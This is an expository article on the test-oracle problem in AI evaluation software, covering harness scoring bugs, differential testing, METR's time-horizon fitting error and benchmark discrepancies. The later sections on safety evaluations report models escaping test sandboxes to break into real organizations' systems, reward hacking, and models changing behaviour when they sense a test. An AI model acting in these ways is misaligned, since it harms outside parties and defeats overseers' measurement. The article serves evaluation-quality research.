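# The test oracle problem in AI safety evaluation: checking harnesses, interpretability tools and reimplemented models

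## What a test oracle is, and why evaluation software lacks one

In software testing, a test oracle is any source of information that testers can use to decide whether a program's output on a given input is correct. A pocket calculator can be the oracle for a program that adds two numbers. Other oracles include a table of known values, a written specification, an older version of the program or a person who knows the subject. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when no practical, trusted oracle exists. Most software for evaluating the safety of AI systems has this problem. It runs a model on a set of tasks and returns a score, such as 63%, but nobody knows beforehand what the score should be.

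*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 text that Michael Bolton reprints on the testing site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". It could consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal design descriptions.

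Howden assumed that testers have an oracle. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with cases where they don't. Some programs were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place" (quoted by Barr and colleagues), so anyone who knew the answer wouldn't need the program. Weyuker and Davis proposed one remedy, the pseudo-oracle, which is a second, independently written version of the program. Testers compare the two versions' outputs. Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. In Bolton's example, a program gives the cosine of 72 as 4.2, which must be wrong because no cosine exceeds 1.

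### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle checks output against a formal specification, and evaluation software has one wherever a score has an exact formula. Intersection over union, for example, measures how well a predicted region of an image matches the true region by dividing the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either. If an object covers 100 pixels, and a model marks 80 of them plus 100 pixels of background, the score is 80/200, or 0.4. A function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library left the wrongly marked background out of the denominator, which would give 0.8 here. The example comes from *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 evaluation harnesses, which are programs that load tasks, call a model, score its answers and report results. Working through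 a small case by hand with the formula would have exposed the fault, but a user found it by comparing the output with that of another implementation.

Testers build a derived oracle from other material, such as documentation, earlier versions, rival implementations or the program's own behaviour on other inputs. Differential testing (running two implementations on the same input) and metamorphic relations (rules that must hold between outputs for related inputs) both fall into this category, as do published results. EleutherAI's open-source Language Model Evaluation Harness once gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores on every summarization task in the LongBench benchmark because of a bug in the metric. Zhao and colleagues report that the bug came to light only when a user looked up the scores in a published paper.

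An implicit oracle can be applied without knowing what the program is for. A crash or a hang nearly always means something is wrong, so when the same harness stopped with an error on a machine with several graphics processors, no one had to know the correct score to see that there was a problem. An exception in safety work is a hacking test where the model's task is to crash a vulnerable program, since the crash is then a success.

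The last kind of oracle is a human, such as a researcher who reads fifty transcripts to check whether the answers that the software labelled as refusals were refusals. People are flexible, but checking takes them a lot of effort, and Barr and colleagues treat that effort as a research problem of its own. Of the 694 publications in the survey, 317 concern specified oracles and only 56 concern cases where no automated oracle is available. Evaluation teams often lack an automated oracle because a benchmark usually comes with a prose description rather than a formal specification.

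### Faults, failures and silent failures

A fault is a mistake in the code, the data or the configuration. A failure is a wrong output that a fault causes on a particular input. This distinction follows *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which adds that a fault can lie dormant until something activates it. Zhao and colleagues describe such a fault in EleutherAI's harness, in the code for BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the question gives too little information. The code assumed that the "unknown" answers sat at fixed positions in a list, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different layout.

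It did so without any error message, which makes it a silent failure, one that produces a plausible result and no sign of trouble. Implicit oracles can't detect these. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reports 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 issues concerning Keras and TensorFlow, two toolkits for building neural networks. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, give reasons to doubt that any all-purpose check would catch such bugs. They list nine kinds of silent bug and identify a fully general oracle for only one, wrong gradients. Gradients are the quantities that guide training, and they can be checked against a numerical approximation. Three kinds have a partial oracle and five have none, so someone has to work out the expected result case by case. Their tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, a library on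 which much AI software runs, and 74% of them had been there for over three years. Some probably lasted because few people call the affected functions, so their age is little evidence of how much damage they did. It does suggest that wide use of a library isn't enough to expose its silent bugs.

An evaluation harness returns an average score over many questions, rather than a pass or fail like an ordinary software test. Zhao and colleagues observe that a fault in the harness may show up only as a small shift in that score.

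### Three things to check

The harness is the most familiar of the three. Most benchmarks have an answer key, which is an oracle for the model's answers but not for the harness. If the key lists B as the answer to question 12, the harness could still extract the wrong letter from the model's reply, match it to the wrong question or count it twice, and the key wouldn't reveal the mistake. A person could find the correct total by grading every reply by hand, but harnesses exist to avoid that work, and a new model has no earlier score to compare with.

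An interpretability tool is software that reports what happens inside a model, such as which internal components produced an answer or which concept a pattern of activity represents. Even careful checking by hand may not show whether the report is correct, because nobody designed the model's internals and so there is no design to compare the report with. An automatic training process adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs were good. Suppose a tool labels a component "deception" because the component is active on twenty deceptive passages. If all twenty also contain quoted speech, the component might only detect quotation marks, and the tool would still have given it the same label.

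A reimplemented model uses the same weights (the numbers that training produced) but runs them with different code, usually to make the model faster or easier to study. The right output has an exact mathematical definition, but calculating it involves billions of multiplications per word, so the only practical standard is the output of another program. Testers usually use the original code as that standard, or reference implementation, but it may contain faults too. They also can't require identical numbers, because computers round as they calculate and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Two correct implementations will often differ in the last digits, so someone has to decide how large a difference to accept.

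### One question on its way through a harness

Take a made-up question: "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?" The answer key has 84.

The harness first turns the question into a prompt by wrapping it in a template, which may add worked examples and an instruction about format, such as "write the final answer after ####". If the template loses that instruction, the model will still answer, but less often in the form the later steps expect. Users of EleutherAI's harness and users of another harness, OpenCompass, got different scores for the same model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in the prompt templates and the scoring logic.

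The harness then sends the prompt to the software that runs the model and stores the text that comes back. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with one such backend and 0.070 with another, because the two backends handled the text in incompatible ways. Someone who had run only the second would have thought the model was weak. When the task is to write and run code, the harness must also record whether the code worked. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes a harness in which two components interpreted a message differently, so the harness recorded every failed script in its database as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and a look at the output all missed the error, which the developers found by forensic analysis of the database.

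Suppose the model replies, "7 × 12 = 84, so there are 84 pencils in the 7 boxes." The harness has to extract the answer, 84. A rule that takes the number after "####" returns nothing, a rule that takes the last number in the reply returns 7, and a rule that looks for an equals sign returns 84. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much the choice of rule can matter. It uses three similar rules to score a single set of replies from the model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The last-number rule gave 90.37%, the "####" rule 87.87%, and a loose rule based on phrases and equals signs 54.59%. All three scores are believable for a model of that size. The highest is not necessarily the right one, because a lenient rule can also give credit for a number that the model did not present as its answer.

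Answer extraction can also favour one model over another. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer, so a model that chose B and then explained why C and D were wrong was scored as answering D. Terse models avoided this error, which gave the authors' fine-tuned model a spurious lead of 29.8 percentage points on one test. The lead was 18 standard deviations from zero, so a significance test would not have exposed the problem. The authors believed the result and wrote it up, but later withdrew it.

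Scoring compares the extracted answer with the key, and it has to treat "84", "84.0" and "84 pencils" as equal. For advanced mathematics, EleutherAI's harness used a tool called Math Verify. Until a fix in August 2025, the harness stripped some formatting that Math Verify needed to read the reference answer, so some correct answers scored zero. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) confirmed the fault by submitting the benchmark's own reference solutions for marking, which scored about 70%.

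Last, the harness combines the results into a score, which requires a policy for replies from which it couldn't extract an answer. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 100 replies are unreadable, counting those as wrong gives 70%, and leaving them out gives 78%. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, which did little harm because only 71 of 102,048 replies were unreadable. The same policy would matter more in a test of dangerous knowledge, because that study treats refusals as unreadable. A model that refused most of the questions would be scored only on the few it answered. Counting its refusals as wrong would instead make it appear to lack the knowledge being tested.

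### Correct software and valid measurement

Whether to count a refusal as wrong involves two questions that people often confuse. The first, about software, is whether the program computes what its makers intended. The second is whether that quantity measures what people care about. A harness may count correct answers to a multiple-choice test on hacking without error, and the total may still be a poor guide to whether the model can break into a network. Zhao and colleagues treat the two problems as independent, because fragile software makes results unreliable even when the metric is sound, and a pointless measurement can be carried out perfectly.

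The border between them isn't always sharp, because an output can be called wrong only if the right output has been specified. Two cases in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, fall on either side of it. In CTI-Bench, the prompt tells the model to put its rating of a software vulnerability on the final line, but the extraction code takes the last rating found anywhere in the reply. The two rules disagree in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them finds a rating. This is a fault, because the code doesn't follow the format the designers set out in the prompt. RedSage-Bench reports several metrics for the same replies and names none of them as the official one. The model Primus-Merged scores 0.3% if its reply must match the key exactly and 80.0% if the reply only has to begin with the right answer. Both figures may be calculated correctly,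 and debugging can't settle which one to believe.

Cross-checks bear mainly on the question of correct software. Two harnesses that both compute the same irrelevant quantity will agree.

### What a cross-check can deliver

At its simplest, a cross-check shows that two numbers differ when they should match. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show which number is wrong. Sometimes a check also locates the fault. The GSM8K experiment did this by holding the model's replies fixed and varying only the extraction rule, so the whole 36-point spread had to arise after the model had finished replying. If a check finds no difference, that is grounds for confidence, but how much depends on which errors the check could have caught.

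A check can raise a false alarm, by reporting a problem where the software is correct, or it can miss a fault. The developers of the harness in *Position* raised a false alarm when they suspected a bug because scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result. The scores stopped there because the model under test always picked the same component for its solutions, and that component could do no better. Barr and colleagues define two properties that rule out these errors. Let G(a) mean that behaviour *a* really is correct, and D(a) that the oracle accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out missed faults on the behaviour tested. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false alarms. In general no oracle can be both, and outside trivial cases nobody has access to G.

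Missed faults are the harder of the two to notice, since a false alarm at least prompts someone to look. They are likely wherever the program and the oracle share a mistake. A passing test shows only that the two agree, as the blog post *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* (2026) puts it. Of the silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch, 96% were invisible to a comparison between the ordinary processor and the graphics processor. (Their tool was built to look beyond what that comparison catches, so the share among all bugs may well be lower.)

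Passing a check is weaker evidence that a pipeline is sound when the check shares the pipeline's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 evaluation pipelines contain a serious fault, and that a check flags 80% of the faulty pipelines and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Then 6 faulty and 63 sound pipelines pass, and the chance that a passing pipeline is faulty drops from 30% to about 9%. If the check instead shares most of the pipelines' mistakes and flags only 10% of the faulty ones, 27 faulty and 63 sound pipelines pass. The chance that a passing pipeline is faulty is then 27 in 90, or 30%, the same as before the check.

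## How evaluation pipelines go wrong, and how the faults came to light

Users of open-source evaluation harnesses report problems on GitHub, the website where most such projects keep their code. GitHub calls each report an issue, whether it describes a bug, requests a feature or asks a question. To see what goes wrong, Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues from 57 harnesses, up to 6 January 2026. They found the harnesses through a community-maintained list of machine learning tools and by searching GitHub for 25 phrases such as "evaluation harness" and "benchmark suite". They kept projects with recent activity and at least 500 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

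Two authors each labelled the same random sample of 377 issues, recording the cause of each issue and the stage of evaluation it affected. For the 327 that concerned running an evaluation, they chose the same cause 78% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They then wrote instructions for a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and revised them until its labels closely matched their own. Its labels for cause were the same as the settled ones 89.3% of the time, and they used it to label the remaining issues. Its accuracy on these may be lower, because they had tuned the instructions to the sample. In total, 16,560 issues concerned running an evaluation.

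Few of these issues were about wrong scores. Missing features caused 24.3% of the issues, poor documentation 20.3%, and missing checks on inputs or outputs 17.2%. Algorithmic errors, where the code runs but calculates the wrong result, caused 8.3%, or about 1,370 issues. But they were the most common cause at the scoring stage, at 25.9% of issues, compared with 0.9% at the installation stage. These percentages are approximate because the model's labels differed from the human ones in about a tenth of cases.

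Algorithmic errors were most common in harnesses that test a single ability, such as writing correct code or withstanding adversarial attacks. Zhao and colleagues report the share as 11.9% in their text and 16.8% in their chart, either of which is the highest for any type of harness. They attribute this to a shortage of reference implementations for checking specialized scoring functions. Many safety evaluations are similarly specialized, so the overall figure of 8.3% may be too low for them.

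The study gives every issue equal weight, whether it is a confusing installation guide or a bug that invalidated a leaderboard. Users can report only the faults they notice, so the issue trackers probably under-represent silent failures. Most harnesses give users little help in spotting them. Only 13 of the 57 (22.8%) can put an error range on a score, and only 5 (8.8%) can warn that a score has dropped since an earlier run.

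### Three silent failures in scoring

The bug that gave a Llama model nearly perfect summarization scores was in the code for ROUGE-L. This metric compares a model's summary with a reference summary by counting the words the two share in the same order. If the reference is "the council approved the budget on Monday" and the model writes "the council passed the budget Monday", five words match in order. They make up 5/6 of the model's summary and 5/7 of the reference, which ROUGE-L combines into a score of 0.77.

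A score near 1.0 means that the model reproduced the reference almost word for word. Even two skilled writers wouldn't do that when summarizing the same document, and LLaMA-3.1-8B is a fairly small model. The score was implausible even without other results to compare it with, and an automatic warning for scores that high could have caught the bug. The user who exposed it was able to check against published scores, but a laboratory running a new safety test for the first time has none.

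The misread answers in BBQ, the test of social bias, are harder to spot from the score. A BBQ-style question might mention a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which was struggling with the technology. If the answer can't be determined from the text, the right answer is "unknown", for which BBQ uses several wordings. The code expected those wordings at fixed positions in its list, from the third to the thirteenth.

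Zhao and colleagues don't report whether this fault raised or lowered the bias score. It could have made a fair model look biased, by counting "not enough information" as a person's name, or made a biased model look fair, by counting a stereotyped answer as "unknown". They also don't report how the fault was found, but they identify the exact positions in the list, which suggests that somebody read the code.

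The third case concerns COMET, a tool that scores machine translations with a neural network. COMET combines the network's layers by giving each a weight, and a setting lets the user choose how to calculate the weights. The default, softmax, gives every layer some weight, while the alternative, sparsemax, can ignore some layers. For example, softmax turns raw values of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while sparsemax turns them into 100%, 0% and 0%.

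COMET checked that "sparsemax" was a permitted setting, but two of its model types never passed the setting to the code that calculates the weights. That code used softmax instead, so the scores differed from what the documentation led users to expect. Zhao and colleagues don't say how the fault was discovered or whether it raised or lowered scores. A user could have found it by scoring the same translations under both settings and seeing that the results were identical.

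### A mistake after scoring

A published result can be wrong even when the harness scores every answer correctly, because people can make mistakes when they draw conclusions from the scores. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, made a mistake at this step. It measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR publishes its estimates and a log of changes on a regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On 3 March 2026 it recorded there that it had corrected "a regularization mistake".

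To estimate a horizon, METR has a system attempt 228 tasks several times each, most of them in software, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program was supposed to choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. In a note on the correction, METR explains that the program instead maximized 10 × L − β², where L is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the data. The β² term is a form of regularization, a penalty statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise. It penalized steepness, so every curve came out slightly too shallow.

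The penalty's effect on the 50% horizon depends on whether the tasks a system attempts are mostly shorter or longer than that horizon. For a strong system, most are shorter. If its results fix the curve at 70% success on four-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 1 falls to 50% at 9.3 hours. With a slope of 0.8 it falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 11.5 hours, so the penalty makes the system look better. The same change lowers the 80% horizon, the length at which the system succeeds four times in five, from 2.3 hours to 2.0. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than the 50% horizon. If its results fix the curve at 30% on four-minute tasks, the same change of slope lowers its 50% horizon from 1.7 minutes to 1.4.

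METR found the same pattern in its real estimates. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. Because strong models are mostly recent, the penalty would also have made progress look somewhat faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine, a news site, reported that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR's corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes.

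The new figure is well inside the old interval, which did not reveal the problem. METR calculates its intervals by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks were in the set, but it could not expose the fault because every repetition used the same faulty program.

METR doesn't say in either place who found the mistake or how. Outsiders could have found it, since METR publishes its analysis code and data, and some of them were already comparing results. Shortly before the correction, an outside analyst's blog post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a different statistical model. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR reported building a similar model that gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The penalty may explain part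 of that gap, but the discussion focused on other explanations, such as errors in the estimated human times and differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. Two models can disagree for many legitimate reasons, so their disagreement is weak evidence of a fault in either.

Removing the penalty still left the right horizon uncertain. When METR tried other reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The standard curve can also behave oddly. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the program fitted a steeper curve, which reached 50% at a shorter task length.

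Restraining the slope had some merit, though METR saw no good reason for its penalty to pull the slope towards zero, which would mean that task length made no difference to success. Pulling each system's slope towards the average is easier to justify, and METR found that giving all systems the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method it tried. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) independently found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

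### Faults in safety evaluations

METR also found faults earlier in its pipeline. In January 2026 it released a new version of its task set, having removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73. The usual reasons for removing or changing a task, according to METR (2026), were that its description was confusing, that a model could easily get credit without doing the task as intended (known as reward hacking), or that the scoring function had errors. METR doesn't say how many tasks each reason applied to. With the new version, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the changed task set and to chance, so the effect of the scoring errors can't be worked out from them.

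METR doesn't say what exposed the individual errors, but its usual procedure gives staff several chances to catch such errors. Before a full evaluation, they run the model on a small set of tasks and adjust the scaffold, the code that gives the model its tools, to deal with spurious failures. Afterwards they search the runs for reward hacking, using language models, keywords and their own reading, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR also says that runs often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

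Some faults cannot be detected from the score. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident a Claude model had reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

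The environments were supposed to keep the models away from real targets, but a score doesn't show whether this worked. If a harness only checks whether the model broke into the practice target, it counts breaking into a real company by mistake as a failure, even though the break-in demonstrates the ability being tested. Reading the transcripts revealed the incidents. Anthropic began its review only after another company disclosed a similar problem.

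Outside reviewers can also find faults if they have access to the right material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can question its reasoning and point out missing evidence, but they would usually need the code, the transcripts or a second set of results to find a scoring bug like the one in BBQ.

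### Which way faults push the score

In ordinary benchmarks, some faults raise scores and others lower them. The ROUGE-L bug and the bug in Hugging Face's code for intersection over union raised scores, while the Math Verify fault and the incompatible backend on TriviaQA lowered them.

A broken test of a dangerous ability is more likely than a working one to miss the ability. For example, a test might require a model to break into a practice server and retrieve a file. The server has to start, the model's tools have to work, its commands have to arrive, the time limit has to be long enough and the scorer has to recognize the file. If any of these goes wrong, the harness will usually record a failure by the model. If each of the five works on 95% of attempts, independently of the others, a model that would always succeed in a working test scores only 77%.

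Faults in tests of harmful behaviour can make models look safer than they are. If a test checks whether a model will delete files it was told to leave alone, and the delete command is broken, every model passes.

People are also less likely to question results that make a model look safe. When a new model does badly at mathematics, its developers have reason to suspect a bug, because they expected better. But a company that wants to release a model welcomes a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, so it has less reason to check the result. The known faults may therefore underrepresent those that made a model look safe.

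Some problems, such as reward hacking or a harness that records failed scripts as successes, raise scores instead of lowering them. In some badly built tests, an agent that does nothing can pass. METR guards against errors in both directions by searching for reward hacking, which makes scores too high, and adjusting for spurious failures, which make them too low.

A model may also score low because it refuses to cooperate. Developers can avoid this by testing a version with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using this method to test how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. In that test, the version with less safety training was more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. Refusals by the ordinary version could have hidden this capability. The method does not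 correct for a broken tool or a faulty scorer, which would affect both versions.

Evaluators can know the likely cause of an error without knowing its direction. Anthropic uses automated audits to look for bad behaviour in its models, and a model may act differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs in 43% of audit transcripts that this recognition had shaped a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The audit makes the model look too safe if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and too dangerous if it misbehaves because it takes the scenario for a harmless fiction. This is a problem of valid measurement rather than a software fault, and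 an outside reader of the system card raised it.

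## Running the same evaluation through two harnesses

Users found several of the faults above by comparing two scores that should have matched. Differential testing does this systematically, by running two or more implementations on the same input and comparing the results. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software*, after he and his colleagues had spent several years using it to test compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation.

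### The method and its record on compilers

The testers first need inputs that reach deep into the software. McKeeman's team generated random C programs. Strings of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, which splits the text into words and symbols, so the team improved the generator in steps until it wrote programs that compiled, ran and printed their results.

The team then ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. Some differences were false alarms, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. The team removed many of these by printing only a few digits of decimal numbers, which hid differences in rounding. They also reran each suspicious program with extra checks and discarded it if it did something the standard doesn't define.

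A generated program was typically 500 to 600 lines long, too long for a person to search for the cause of a difference. A tool therefore shortened it by deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change only if the difference was still there. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it usually left only a few lines. One result was the expression 1 == 1 == 1, which one compiler rejected as a syntax error even though it is valid C.

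Finally, a person had to decide which compiler was wrong. Most of the bugs were in the compilers Digital used for comparison, not in its own. A tester who had treated those compilers as correct would have changed code that already worked.

The largest early success came from Csmith, a program generator that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which is for bugs that block a release. Every compiler tested, including some used for safety-critical systems, silently produced wrong code from a valid program. In one version of GCC, a short function that tested whether 1 was greater than 255 returned true.

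When Yang and colleagues compared three or more compilers, they could suspect any whose output differed from the majority's. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but they would have missed an error that every compiler shared. Experiments on other kinds of program have found many shared errors.

Csmith worked so well partly because C has a detailed standard. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds where the compiler may choose, and Csmith wrote programs whose output did not depend on any of them. Each program therefore had one right output on a given type of machine, and if two compilers disagreed, at least one was faulty. Benchmarks rarely have rules that strict, so two harnesses can give different scores either because one has a bug or because their developers made different choices that the benchmark allows.

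### One harness, two backends

In other ways, harnesses are easier to test than compilers. The benchmark supplies the inputs, and the harness usually scores each question separately, so when two harnesses' totals differ, a tester can narrow the problem to a single question that they marked differently.

The TriviaQA discrepancy arose within a single harness, EleutherAI's. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 with vLLM, a program for running models quickly, and 0.070 with the backend based on Hugging Face's software. Zhao and colleagues trace the gap to incompatible assumptions about tokenization (how software splits text into the pieces a model reads) and about how the model should generate its reply.

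They don't say which assumption was responsible, but a made-up example shows how a small mismatch could have such a large effect. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and the scorer accepts only "Paris". One backend stops at the end of the line and returns "Paris", while the other lets the model continue and returns "Paris" followed by an invented trivia question. Both replies give the right answer, but an exact comparison would mark the second one wrong, and the same error would occur on nearly every question.

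The lower score is much more suspicious, although the two scores don't prove which backend was at fault. TriviaQA has no answer options to guess from, so a fault that could easily spoil right answers would hardly ever produce them for most of the test. A tester could check this by reading ten replies to questions that the model got right through vLLM and wrong through the other backend. At least 54.5% of the questions must be of this kind, so they would be easy to find. Probably no one would have investigated a smaller gap, such as 0.615 against 0.600.

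### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA models scored much lower there on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the investigation. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published. The investigators ran eight models through both, and through a third implementation in HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. Five of the models show the pattern:

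| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's harness lowered the strong models' scores but raised those of some weak ones. It also moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. A user who compared the two harnesses on LLaMA-7B alone would have found almost no difference.

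The prompts were nearly the same, and all three gave the model five worked examples before the question. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject of the exam, which EleutherAI's harness left out. HELM and EleutherAI's harness put "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI's also put "Choices:" before the options.

The implementations differed more in how they obtained an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. HELM had the model write its answer and checked whether it was the right letter. If the right answer was A, and the model's most probable next token was "Zygote" but A was the most probable of the four letters, the original code marked the model right and HELM marked it wrong.

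EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, including both the letter and the text after it. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.6 and the letter B a probability of 0.2. The text of answer A is long and unusually worded, so its probability given the letter is only 0.001, while the shorter text of answer B has a probability of 0.01. The complete answers have probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.002, so the harness takes B as the model's answer, even though the letter A was three times as likely as B. Dividing each answer's log probability by its length reduces the penalty on long answers, and the harness had an option for this.

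This method probably caused most of the gap, but Hugging Face didn't test it separately from the prompt. It could also explain why some weak models did better. A model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter may still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the other answers.

EleutherAI's harness computed what its developers had written it to compute, although a majority vote would have judged it wrong. Counting the full answer to which a model assigns the highest probability as its choice is a reasonable way to run a multiple-choice exam. The mistake was to compare the harness's scores with LLaMA's published ones as if both came from the same test. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

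### How much settings can move a score

Hugging Face's finding is now old, and the problem has become smaller on simple benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how four software libraries handle GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each library worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are, were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with a single implementation.

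Developers' own GPQA Diamond scores are also fairly close to independent measurements. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models, each from a different developer, with its own measurements. For GPT-5, for example, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant. Because Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, a published score would have had to be off by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. The comparison is therefore good evidence against large errors or exaggeration on this benchmark, but it couldn't detect a fault that shifted a score by two points. It also covers only one exam, which is unusually easy to reimplement.

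Agents are harder to compare, because the scaffold around the model differs as well as the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real bugs in software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even the interface for calling a model can matter. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, between its own interface and the standard one. (Companies that serve the same open model can also get different results from it.)

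The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial product for finding out how much a model can do. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has a purpose closer to the second. If the team's score is lower than another laboratory's, its harness may be working correctly and the score may still understate the danger.

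### A memory limit on Terminal-Bench

A difference in scores can also be partly innocent and partly due to a fault. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in 2026, describes such a case on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent works through a command line inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

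The benchmark recommended an amount of memory for each task but didn't specify how to enforce it. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a strict limit, so it killed any container that went over it, even for a moment. The company that ran containers for the official leaderboard let them exceed the same amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The share of attempts that ended in an infrastructure error fell from 5.8% with the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

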